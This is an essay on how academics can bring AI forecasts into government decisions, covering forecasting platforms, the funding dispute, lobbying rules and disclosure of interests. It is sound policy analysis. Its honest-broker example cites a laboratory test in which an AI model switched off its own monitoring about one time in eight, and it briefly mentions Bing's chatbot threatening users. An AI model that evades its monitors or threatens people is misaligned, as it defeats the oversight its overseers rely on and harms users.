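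RAND, an American research organisation, runs a forecasting initiative that includes INFER, which absorbed an earlier crowd-forecasting project from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. Like Metaculus, the initiative draws on a crowd instead of a panel selected to represent particular professions. RAND also does policy research and has staff who work to make its research useful to Congress. An academic might therefore contribute most by suggesting questions about things a government could act on, such as whether companies will report a certain kind of AI incident, and by explaining which public records would settle them.

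## Bringing forecasts into officials' decisions

A forecast usually passes through several people before it reaches a minister. An analyst has to notice it, a policy official has to put it in a memo, and senior officials have to keep it in. The best evidence on this comes from interviews with American foreign policy and intelligence officials. The evidence on AI comes mostly from people who run forecasting organisations or argue about whether to fund them. None of these sources has measured whether forecasts improved officials' decisions.

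### From the forecaster to the minister

Suppose a panel gives a 60% chance that an AI system will cause a serious failure at a British hospital within a year. An analyst would probably be the first person in government to see the forecast, and would have to decide whether to trust it. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports on 25 interviews with American policy experts and former analysts. The interviewees wanted to know who the forecasters were, why the organisers had chosen them, who wrote the question and when. One also wanted to know what made the event less likely, as well as what made it more likely. If the panel's report leaves this information out, a busy analyst may discard the forecast.

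Otherwise she passes it to a policy official who is writing a submission, the memo that sets out a minister's options and recommends one. The official may well change "60%" to "likely". In American intelligence reports, "likely" officially covers anything from 55% to 80%. If the panel raised its forecast to 78% a month later, the submission would still read "likely", even though the odds would have more than doubled, from 3:2 to about 7:2.

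Readers also interpret such words differently. When Ciocca and colleagues asked what probability "moderately likely" meant, most answers fell between 50% and 75%. Philip Tetlock told a panel in June 2026 that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). He thinks prominent experts prefer such phrases because an exact number can damage their reputation if it turns out badly.

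Senior officials and the private office (the civil servants who manage what the minister reads) must then clear the submission. James Newport, a former senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury, thinks they would probably send back a bare percentage as too technical. He has worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly, and doubts that most ministers would know what to do with a probability. This is one person's experience, but he has seen the process from the inside, which few forecasters have.

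Some politicians do want numbers. *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 1973 Henry Kissinger, then in charge of American foreign policy, said it would help to have "estimates of the relevant betting odds". A researcher rarely knows whether the minister reading her forecast will want a number, so she can write a sentence that still makes sense if somebody removes it. In the hospital example, she might write, "The panel thinks a serious failure is more likely than not (about 60%), mainly because hospitals are installing these systems faster than they can test them." Without the figure in brackets, the minister still learns that the panel put the chance above 50%, and why.

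### Which question, and how exact an answer

Newport now runs the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation that has held workshops for the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the department responsible for technology. He argues that forecasters spend weeks on the wording of a question and far less time finding out whether anyone needs the answer. The senior officials he meets often don't know which risks they should be looking at. People who build AI forecasting tools have told him that their users mostly wanted help finding the right questions. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said at the Harvard Kennedy School event that researchers often start with the academic literature when they should start with what policymakers want to know.

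Newport also believes that officials don't care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when he is right. Suppose a department could require a £20 million safety check on hospital AI, which would halve the chance of an accident costing £400 million.

- If the chance of an accident is 40%, the check prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 40% × £400 million, or £80 million.
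- If the chance is 20%, it prevents £40 million.
- If the chance is 10%, it prevents £20 million, exactly what it costs.

If money is the only consideration, the department should require the check whenever the chance of an accident is above 10%. Correcting the forecast from 11% to 9% would reverse the decision, but correcting it from 30% to 28% would not, so extra accuracy is valuable only near 10%. If the check prevented a tenth of accidents instead of half, it would be worth its cost only when the chance of an accident was above 50%. A researcher who knows how well such checks work may therefore help this official more than one who can improve the accident forecast.

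Newport excuses small errors in a forecast but accepts that it must not be wildly wrong. Some forecasts of AI progress have been wildly wrong, including the expert panel's forecasts of programming results.

In his view, numbers help mainly by exposing disagreement. Two officials may agree that a company "could" miss a safety deadline when one means 20% and the other 60%. Once they write the numbers down, they have to discuss the gap, and one may turn out to know that the company has lost half its testing team. This seems right, and it doesn't require either official to be a good forecaster. Nearly all the American officials whom Ciocca and colleagues interviewed similarly thought that analysts who disagreed with a crowd's forecast should explain why.

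Newport has a commercial interest in this view. The Swift Centre offers its forecasting to organisations that want to improve their decisions, according to *Swift Centre*, an exhibitor listing from London Tech Week. He also doesn't compare teams that wrote down probabilities with teams that didn't, so his account explains how numbers might help but doesn't show how often they do.

### A competition for policy advice

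In February 2026 the Swift Centre launched a competition to show what AI policy advice based on forecasts could look like. *Bridging the Gap on AI Safety Policy*, Newport's article about the competition, argues that most AI policy work reads like a review of technical risks, which is of little use to an official with 15 minutes to read and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

The centre's forecasters first produced five forecasts with detailed reasons, all about events in the next 18 to 24 months. The forecasts covered how independently AI systems could act, jobs in British finance and IT, a possible crash in AI investment, decisions by G20 countries on autonomous weapons, and biological threats involving language models. Entrants chose one forecast and wrote to a named political leader, following a template of about four pages. They had to explain the background, set out up to three options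 with their costs and risks, say how the government would carry them out, and recommend one. They could disagree with the forecast if they explained why.

The centre received 29 submissions and published them all. The judges had worked in energy, national security, the military, international affairs and AI policy in Britain and the US. Newport's article doesn't include the judges' marks or reasons, but it highlights four entries, on India's exposure to a crash in AI chip companies, British military doctrine on autonomous weapons, a national programme for developing offensive cyber tools with AI, and deaths from an outbreak linked to a language model. The titles of at least the first two name a country and a specific problem, in keeping with the brief, but there is too little information to infer much more about what the judges valued.

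The format came from Newport's view of how governments decide. An issue first attracts attention outside government, then officials monitor it, tell senior colleagues and ask for direction. Somebody writes down options for the minister only later. He thinks most AI safety organisations work on the first stages, and that he has had more success by going straight to drafting the advice, or even the legislation. A finished draft saves officials time and makes them less likely to lose the point as they pass an idea along.

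An academic has reasons to be cautious about copying this. A draft from outside may overlook a legal obstacle or a promise the minister made last week, and an official will notice. Recommending one option also involves the researcher in politics more than many want. She could instead offer the two parts of the memo that depend most on her knowledge, which are what is likely to happen and how much each option would change it. The centre planned to send the best entries to decision-makers, but publishing 29 memos doesn't show that an official used any of them.

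### What happened to the government platforms

Forecasts might reach decisions more easily if officials made the forecasts themselves, and both the British and American governments have tried this. Newport says that Britain has closed its internal forecasting market and that American intelligence has ended its own. Public records confirm the American closure but leave some doubt about the British one.

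The British platform, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging in each morning to forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Participants submitted probabilities directly instead of trading, so the platform wasn't strictly a market. A year after its launch, 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. Ciocca and colleagues presented it as a model for the US. But they judged its success mainly by how many people took part, which doesn't show whether anyone used the forecasts.

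In February 2023 INFER, the American platform that RAND now runs, announced that it and the British programme would compare forecasts on the same questions about science and technology (INFER, 2023). The British programme had about 2,000 forecasters by then. INFER lists the joint question set, which included AI, as closing on 1 January 2024.

That August the Cabinet Office (2024) published a notice inviting companies to express interest in supplying an off-the-shelf platform for combining numerical forecasts on "high priority questions", without promising a contract. The notice is consistent with Newport's claim that the old platform closed, but it also suggests that part of the government still wanted one. The government doesn't seem to have announced a closure, so his claim remains the main evidence for it.

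British public bodies can also buy forecasts, in which case the work at least starts with a customer who wants the answer. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's procurement website, lists a £66,201 contract for "assessing and forecasting AI developments, outcomes and risks", which ran from January to March 2024.

*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Resnick Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) provides a fuller record of the American experience. US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on a classified network in 2010. Participants traded in points, not money. For example, a contract might award 100 points if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If it traded at 60 points, the implied chance of a test by that date was about 60%. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts.

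The market's backers then needed an office to run it permanently and get its forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, took it on but later handed it back to the research agency that had helped create it. The agency's leaders decided that running a finished system wasn't their job. Funding ran out in 2020. One interviewee estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime, or one or two a year.

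Poor accuracy doesn't seem to be why it ended. Resnick Samotin and colleagues describe its forecasts as more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports, though a 2019 commentary by David Mandel, cited by Ciocca and colleagues, argues that it was too soon to tell whether they were. But if analysts hardly ever cited the forecasts, greater accuracy could not have made much difference to what policymakers read.

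### Why American analysts rarely used the forecasts

Resnick Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about these forecasting programmes. They sorted the answers under five possible obstacles, and an answer could count towards more than one.

| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, or no office was responsible for them | 15 (60%) |
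| Decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities | 14 (56%) |
| People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 12 (48%) |
| The platforms took too much time or were hard to use | 2 (8%) |
| People distrusted methods they couldn't follow | 2 (8%) |

The percentages are less exact than they look. The main question was how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage. The interviewers inferred obstacles from the answers and counted an obstacle if any interviewer thought an answer related to it. They had found most interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or academic research, so the sample probably left out sceptics who had never looked at the platforms.

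Some career concerns discouraged officials from using forecasting platforms. Interviewees thought middle managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes. A crowd forecast can also give a junior analyst's view as much weight as a senior colleague's, which the senior colleague would probably dislike. One former analyst had assumed the platforms were for people who were "bored" and had no proper job.

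Ciocca and colleagues found that most interviewees preferred percentages to words, which seems to contradict the second obstacle. The two studies probably overlap, since both report 25 interviews, Horowitz worked on both, and they contain some of the same remarks. The interviewees were most likely answering different questions. An official who has to receive a probability may prefer a percentage and still doubt that it will affect the decision. One interviewee argued that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%, which is also true of the safety check in the hospital example.

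Most interviewees thought a senior supporter could overcome this lack of interest. If an under-secretary asked to see the crowd's forecast, analysts would have a reason to include it. Sixty per cent supported requiring analysts to mention such forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, though others expected this to become a formality.

An outside academic can't change how an intelligence agency promotes its staff, but she can ask who wants a forecast before helping to produce it. If nobody in the department will ask for it, it will probably go unread.

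Commercial experience suggests the same. The founder of Cultivate Labs, which helped build INFER, says his companies have worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks over 20 years. He says clients left because too few staff took part or because leaders ignored the results, never because the forecasts weren't accurate enough. Leaders sometimes ignored a forecast, he says, when acting on it would have meant admitting a mistake. His explanation matches the American interviews, though he has a commercial interest in blaming his customers' culture rather than his product. He suggests that leaders agree in advance how a forecast will affect a decision. For instance, a department might promise to bring forward its review of hospital AI if the forecast chance of a serious failure passes 25%, and would then have to explain itself if it did nothing.

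### The dispute over funding

In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, a successful forecaster, argued that donors in the effective altruism movement should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute. After that much spending, he said, somebody should be able to point to a forecast that led to a demonstrably better decision. He contrasted forecasting with campaigns that have freed hundreds of millions of hens from cages, and with a malaria charity that he credited with saving about 200,000 lives.

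Abramovitch also thinks people in the field started with a tool and then looked for problems to solve with it. Forecasting is enjoyable and competitive, so people can spend hours refining a probability from 57% to 53% and believe they are helping the world. Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, an online prediction market, for about a year, and has made money on another. His reputation would benefit if forecasting were useful, which makes his criticism more credible, though he also wants the funding for forecasting to go to other causes.

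Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, replied that much of its influence isn't public. He says its research has informed decisions about AI companies' safety policies and that the institute has advised senior American national security officials. It has presented to, or is in contact with, the Congressional Budget Office, the US government's centre for AI standards and Britain's technology department. Major reports, including the International AI Safety Report, cite its work. Rosenberg declared his interest at the start, and he concedes that forecasting research still has many flaws and has fallen far short of what he hoped.

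Rosenberg's clearest public example concerns Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Participants in the institute's 2022 tournament predicted that AI models would soon score close to the maximum on most existing benchmarks, which would then be of little use for comparing better models. The tournament also suggested that progress on those benchmarks would not change the minds of people who disagreed about the danger from AI, so a funder that wanted to settle such disagreements would need different tests. Coefficient Giving later invited researchers to apply for funding to build better benchmarks. Its public announcement cites the tournament, and Rosenberg says the institute was told that the tournament had contributed to the idea.

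This is a good example of a forecast contributing to a decision, and it supports Newport's point about accuracy. Participants underestimated how quickly models would improve on several benchmarks, but they were right that models would soon be too good for the existing tests, and that was enough for the funder's purpose. It answers Abramovitch less well, because many people who worked on AI could see the same thing, so Coefficient Giving might have acted anyway. The funder was also unusually receptive, since it has commissioned research from the institute and, under its old name, paid for Ciocca and colleagues' report. Influencing a government department with no interest in forecasting would be much harder.

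Rosenberg's other examples show that officials listened, but not that they made better decisions as a result, and outsiders can't check the confidential examples. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that influence can also be harmful, and suspected that low forecasts of extinction risk had made companies' safety policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work for companies had mostly been about biological and cyber risks, on which experts and superforecasters largely agree.

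Abramovitch's comparison is demanding too. A charity can count the nets it hands out, and trials have measured how well nets prevent malaria. Few think tanks could pass an equivalent test. Rosenberg would rather compare his institute with think tanks and organisations that provide public data. That comparison is fairer, but it doesn't show that the institute deserves the money, because those organisations may not be good value either. When a critic suggested judging the institute against other spending on AI safety, Rosenberg broadly agreed.

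Newport partly agrees with Abramovitch. He says funders spent tens of millions on platforms and reports that hardly any officials read, while he couldn't find money for training that the civil service and the Bank of England had wanted. Before he joined the Swift Centre, he had hoped to run that training himself. Some funders have already lost interest. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, a notice from a small group that develops forecasting tools, mentions a forecasting fund at Coefficient Giving that has since closed.

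Abramovitch is right that no public example shows a government making a better decision about AI because of a forecast. This doesn't prove that forecasts are useless, partly because hardly anyone has tested their effects in a controlled way. Researchers could run a trial in which they give forecasts to some policy teams and not to others, then ask independent readers to compare the teams' advice. One academic who joined the debate knew of no randomised trials of forecasting's effects, but said she was working on one. Meanwhile, a researcher deciding whether to spend an afternoon on a forecast needs an official who will use it, but doesn't need to settle whether the field deserved $100 million.

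### A number, a range, a scenario or a list of questions

A single number is the best thing to offer when an official has a clear question and the answer could change what she does. The researcher can check by asking, "Would you do anything differently if this were 10% instead of 50%?" If she says no, a more careful estimate won't help her. If she says yes, the researcher should give the number with its date, its source and the main reason for it. Rounding to the nearest 5%, as one American official suggested, avoids false precision for most events, but it is a bad rule for rare disasters because it turns both 0.1% and 2% into zero.

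Giving a range is more honest when experts disagree, as long as the official knows what it represents. If ten forecasters all give 10%, the median is 10%. It is also 10% if five give 1% and five give 19%, although nobody in that group believes it, and an official who hears only the median won't know that the group is split. However, each side in an argument can quote the end of a range it likes. It helps to add a sentence on why the forecasters disagree, such as whether they expect hospitals to notice a fault before it harms anyone.

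A scenario is a short account of how something might happen, which suits officials who have to prepare for an event. A hospital regulator might learn more from reading how a faulty update could spread through 40 hospitals in one night than from the probability that it will. The founder of Cultivate Labs has found that leaders ignore a 63% forecast on a narrow question but will engage with it as part of a larger story. But details make a story less probable as well as more convincing. If an accident needs three things to go wrong, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is only 12.5%. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes one remedy, which is to write several scenarios and then forecast specific events that would show which one was coming true.

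When officials don't yet know what to worry about, a short list of questions may help most. Each question should come with a decision that depends on the answer. For hospital AI, the researcher might suggest asking whether staff can still do the work when the system is off, who finds out when it makes a mistake, and how many hospitals use the same supplier. The department could answer all of these by phoning a few hospitals. If many of them shared one supplier, the department would have a good reason to ask forecasters how likely that supplier is to fail.

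## Staying independent and declaring interests

An official who relies on a researcher will eventually want to know who pays her and what she hopes the government will do. The researcher also needs to know when her advice counts as lobbying, which is defined by statute. The evidence on funding and policy goals comes from journalism, interviews and position papers, most of them American, and much of it concerns companies and large funders more than individual academics.

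### Where informing ends and lobbying begins

Penn State's matching scheme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, describes lobbying as trying to influence how lawmakers act on an issue, although the legal definitions are more specific. It gives congressional offices evidence about bills and programmes but no opinions on them. One senator's lawyer said the researchers provided what the office needed, whereas lobbyists came "asking us for something". Giving evidence without opinions is a good rule of thumb, but a researcher can still favour one side through her choice of evidence.

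In the United States, three sets of rules matter most to an academic.

- Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations must register the people they pay to lobby. Broadly, an employee counts as a lobbyist if she makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of her working time on lobbying over three months. Contacts with members of Congress, their staff and senior executive officials can count, but most career civil servants fall outside the definition. So does a written answer to an official's request for specific information.
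- Private universities and most non-profits have charitable tax status, which they can lose if lobbying becomes a substantial part of what they do. Urging an aide to support a named bill is lobbying under these rules. A full and fair analysis of the bill generally isn't, even if it reaches a conclusion, unless the researcher sends it only to people on one side.
- Universities generally can't charge the cost of lobbying to federal grants.

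Twenty per cent of working time is one day a week, so an academic who spends a few hours a month talking to policy staff will almost never need to register as a lobbyist. But a single email about a bill can still count as lobbying for tax purposes, and she should not charge that time to her grant. State universities often have additional rules.

The British register is narrower. Under a 2014 act, it covers consultant lobbyists, who are paid by clients to contact ministers or the permanent secretaries who head government departments. A university lecturer discussing her own research doesn't need to register, but an academic who takes a company's money to put its case to a minister may have to. A company's in-house lobbyists are exempt, and contact with backbench MPs or ordinary civil servants doesn't count. Scotland has a separate register that includes organisations' own staff, but only for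 live conversations with ministers, members of the Scottish Parliament and a few others. Researchers can check the current details with their university's policy or legal office.

### What registers and information laws reveal

Registers help show who has regular access to officials. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which industry had hired 85% of the people lobbying on AI in Washington in 2023. It also reports that industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission that year. These figures don't show what anyone said, and they leave out most academics and many advocates. British departments publish lists of ministers' outside meetings, but they usually describe the subject in only a few words, and a call to a junior official won't appear at all.

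Freedom-of-information laws go further because they let anyone ask for emails and notes. The American federal law covers government agencies but not Congress. State laws usually cover public universities, so a journalist may be able to get a professor's email to a congressional aide from the university. In Britain the law covers government departments and nearly all universities. It also covers the two houses of Parliament as institutions, but not their individual members.

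Officials can withhold some information, such as personal data or, in many cases, advice on a policy still in development. If nobody took notes of a phone call, there is no record to release. Even formal contact can be hard to trace. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied public comments on American AI policy in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, and had to file an information request for 146 comments that an agency had not published.

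A researcher should assume that a newspaper may one day print any email she sends to officials. She also can't rely on officials learning about her interests from a register.

### Reporting, setting out options or arguing for one

A researcher who follows all these rules still has to decide how far to push a policy. Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, described the main choices in his book *The Honest Broker* (2007). A science arbiter answers officials' factual questions, an honest broker sets out a range of options and what each would do, and an issue advocate argues for one of them. Pielke also described a pure scientist, who publishes her findings and leaves others to use them, but a researcher who talks with officials has already gone beyond that role.

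The civil servant in the earlier example asked whether AI models switch off their own monitoring. As an arbiter, the researcher would answer that one model did so about one time in eight in one laboratory test. As an honest broker, she might add that the department could require companies to run the monitor where the model can't reach it, require them to report every failure, or wait for tests in real offices. As an advocate, she would recommend one of these options.

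Sticking to the facts is the easiest position for a researcher to defend, and it helps her keep the trust of people who disagree about policy. But when experts dispute a risk, they often dispute which facts are relevant. The case for extinction risk rests largely on argument, so an official who hears only about laboratory results may think there is nothing else to worry about. Officials new to the subject may also not know what to ask.

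Setting out options leaves the choice to people whom voters can remove. It also works when the researcher and the official disagree about the danger, since some options, such as reporting failures, make sense under both views. But the researcher chooses which options to list. If she offers three strict rules and one lax one, a fairly strict rule will look like the moderate choice. She may also know little about costs or the law. Pielke thought groups with varied expertise were usually better at setting out options than one person.

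Officials expect advocacy from groups such as ControlAI, but if an academic campaigns for a policy, they may treat her next piece of evidence as part of the campaign. Her knowledge of AI models also doesn't make her an authority on whether a rule would do more good than harm. Still, advocacy is the natural choice for someone who thinks a disaster is likely and knows what would prevent it. Officials also often ask what she would do, and refusing to answer can seem evasive.

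Pielke worried most about advocates who present their preferences as science, for example by saying "The evidence shows that the government must license AI models." Evidence about danger can't show this alone, because whether to license models also depends on what licences would cost and how much risk people should accept. It is sensible for a researcher to give the evidence first, then the options, then her own preference, so that the official can stop her once he has what he needs.

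To see which roles people play in practice, Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments on 40 American government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did, while civil society groups cited at least twice as many sources of every type. Tran and colleagues consider businesses to be issue advocates, universities closer to science arbiters, and civil society groups honest brokers. The last label is doubtful, because a campaigner can cite many varied sources in support of a single demand, and the data don't record which policies each comment favoured.

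Their figures on self-citation are more useful to academics. Of the research works that university commenters cited, 40% had an author from the commenter's own university, compared with an equivalent figure of 16% for businesses. The 40% figure overstates self-promotion, because a law professor who cites a stranger in her university's computer science department counts as citing herself. Still, it is a good reason for academics to send officials other people's work too, preferably a critic's.

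### The complaint about a small network

The best-known dispute about independence in this field began in October 2023 with Bordelon's (2023) Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The fellows got their posts through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical backgrounds and, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, helps them find one- or two-year placements. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

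Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought the network was shifting attention from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy, to speculative catastrophes. Other critics saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and a senior Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board. Raji also argued that licences for advanced AI, which some experts in the network favoured, would protect the largest companies from competitors.

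Those named rejected both complaints. Horizon's director said the fellowship pursued no policy goals and did not select people for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said it funded many people who didn't share its concerns, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from Anthropic. Two senators' offices replied that the senators made their own decisions.

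Horizon's denial looks less convincing given a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that Bordelon found. The document said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, but that they needn't hold any particular worldview.

Part of the story was about the kind of private contact academics have with officials. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, told several people by email that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the email's recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. That month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. RAND's spokesman said that Alstott wanted privacy because the draft wasn't final, and that funders could not influence RAND's analysis.

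Circulating a draft privately is normal, and a grant doesn't make a proposal wrong. But staff can't take the grant into account if they don't know about it, and they wouldn't necessarily have learned of it from a lobbying register or through the federal information law.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had also helped to shape the reporting requirements for AI developers in President Biden's executive order on AI. If so, this influence was much more concrete. But it didn't last, because Donald Trump overturned the order after taking office in January 2025 (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025).

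The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated the complaint about Horizon after the change of government, this time in connection with export controls on advanced chips. Meanwhile, the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has made it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, though it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

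The best defence of the network is that Congress had so few technical staff that, without it, many offices might have relied even more on company lobbyists. Bordelon shows that the fellows had access, but not that they changed any bill. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". That was an exaggeration, at least about the fellows, because Horizon listed many of their placements and biographies on its website.

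A shortage of staff explains why an office would accept a fellow, but it doesn't answer the complaint about narrowness, because it doesn't explain why one funder with a particular concern should supply so many. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. That is a reasonable standard for academics too. A researcher whose grant arrives through an intermediary should name the original source of the money.

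### Industry money and academic advice

Companies have more money than any foundation, and they too can reach officials through academics. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, academia and civil society to study regulatory capture, which they define as industry influence that produces policy against the public interest. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured, but many worried about how much influence companies had.

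Influence through academia came up in 10 of the 17 interviews, fewer than agenda-setting (15) or direct advocacy (13). Interviewees described companies paying for laboratories, professorships and relief from teaching, and inviting academics onto advisory boards. Universities also depend on companies for the computing power that research on large models requires. One interviewee asked a group of corporate critics at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had.

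A former congressional staffer pointed out that a company can find academics who already agree with it and help them to be heard, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 academics hold sincere views on a proposed rule, split evenly for and against, and each meets officials once a year. A company then pays for teaching relief for 20 of the opponents, who use the time to meet officials four times a year instead of once. Officials now have 50 meetings with supporters and 110 with opponents, so they hear the company's view in 69% of meetings even though the academics are evenly split.

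A researcher may truthfully say that their funder has no say in their conclusions, but an official also needs to know that the funding is part of the reason the official is hearing from this researcher rather than another. The same applies to funding from foundations that worry about AI catastrophe.

The interviews are better evidence of how influence might work than of how much there is. Wei and colleagues openly state the study's limits and funding. They showed interviewees a table of possible mechanisms before asking which were relevant, and counting mentions doesn't measure effects. They interviewed nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They did the study at RAND, with gifts from its supporters. They limited it to corporate influence, so it doesn't examine philanthropic networks like the one Bordelon described.

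Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), searched news coverage of major AI events for evidence of corporate influence. They found 27 patterns of influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a poor source on private conversations, though, because they include only what reporters discovered.

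Industry-funded academics often know the most, which is the strongest objection to keeping them away from officials. People who have worked with a company's models can explain things that outsiders have to guess, and Wei and colleagues accept that governments need this expertise. A researcher with industry funding can still talk to officials, but she should avoid being their only source on a rule that would affect her funder.

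### When asking for more evidence causes delay

Advice can also serve an interest without recommending anything. Casper and colleagues argue that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can delay regulation, as similar calls did for tobacco and fossil fuels.

One argument starts from the claim that the existing evidence on AI risk is lopsided, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore tend to neglect the dangers that are hardest to study.

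Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules might require developers to register large models, report incidents or assess risks. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, of which they thought Britain had only one in place in February 2025, a government AI institute.

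The argument is persuasive for light measures such as incident reporting. The best objection is that it has no clear stopping point. Somebody can imagine a new danger every week, and a lack of evidence about each would seem to justify another report. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation is far less burdensome than a ban and that many large developers have already promised to do much of it. This partly answers the objection, but an official still has to ask whether anyone would use the information. The comparison with tobacco is also limited, because some scientists with no stake in AI companies find the evidence for catastrophe weak.

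When a researcher advises that more research is needed, she can avoid causing needless delay by also saying which study would settle the question, how long it would take, and what the department could safely do in the meantime.

Casper and colleagues also noticed a failure of disclosure in a 2024 article they criticise, in which 17 academics argued that far-reaching AI rules should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the 17, including a vice-president at Meta and several founders of AI firms, had company ties that the article left out. The authors later added a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations", but a policymaker reading it could not tell which authors or which affiliations.

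### Letting the field speak together

Rishi Bommasani, the first author of that article, argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) that the NeurIPS conference, which attracted more than 16,000 people in 2024, should work out what AI researchers agree on and tell policymakers. Officials could then check a statement to see whether a view was common, instead of trusting whichever academic had answered their email.

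Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who either reach agreement through discussion or describe their disagreement in standard terms for likelihood. Governments edit the summary line by line, but scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. He suggests that NeurIPS start small, with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

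He would begin with technical questions that delay policy, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy and how to decide which models a rule should cover. Biden's order used the computing power needed to train a model, and researchers disagree about whether that is a good guide to risk.

Bommasani points out that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy, in answer to the objection that policy isn't the conference's job. He also responds to the objection that AI researchers are too divided, saying that climate scientists were divided too and that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it. He admits that the conference depends heavily on funding from AI companies, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this.

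Critics of the climate panel, whom he cites, raise a more serious objection, which is that a group seeking agreement tends to concentrate on expected outcomes and play down extreme ones. Experts disagree most about the extreme outcomes of AI, and officials may most need advice on them. Recording dissent would help, but a busy official may read only the agreed summary.

Consensus statements are also slow to produce. The climate panel has produced six main reports in 37 years, while an aide may need an answer within days. A consensus statement would therefore be most useful as a source for an individual researcher to cite. She could tell the aide what the field agrees on, then add what has happened since the statement was published and where she disagrees with it.

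### What to declare, and when

A researcher should disclose enough for an official to judge her advice, without taking up the meeting. She should say who employs her, whom she speaks for, who funds her work, any paid consulting she does or shares she holds, and what she already believes about the risk. The details below are invented.

> "I'm a lecturer at a public university, but I'm speaking for myself. A foundation that worries about AI catastrophe pays for about half of my research, and its main donor has invested in an AI company. A different AI company gave my group free computing for the study I'm going to describe. That company saw the paper before we published it but couldn't change it. Last year I did two days of paid consulting for a third company, on how to test its models. I don't own shares in any of them. I think AI could cause a catastrophe and I'd like stricter rules, which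 some good people in my field would oppose. I'll tell you when I'm giving an opinion and not a finding, and I can put you in touch with someone who disagrees with me."

This declaration takes about a minute. In a real conversation, the researcher would name the foundation, the donor and the companies, because an official can't look up "an AI company". She mentions the free computing because it is worth money, even though no money changed hands. If her partner worked for one of these companies, she would declare that too.

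A researcher should disclose her own beliefs too, because they may affect her advice more than a small consulting fee would. Forecasters who earn a living from forecasting should likewise say so when they defend it to officials.

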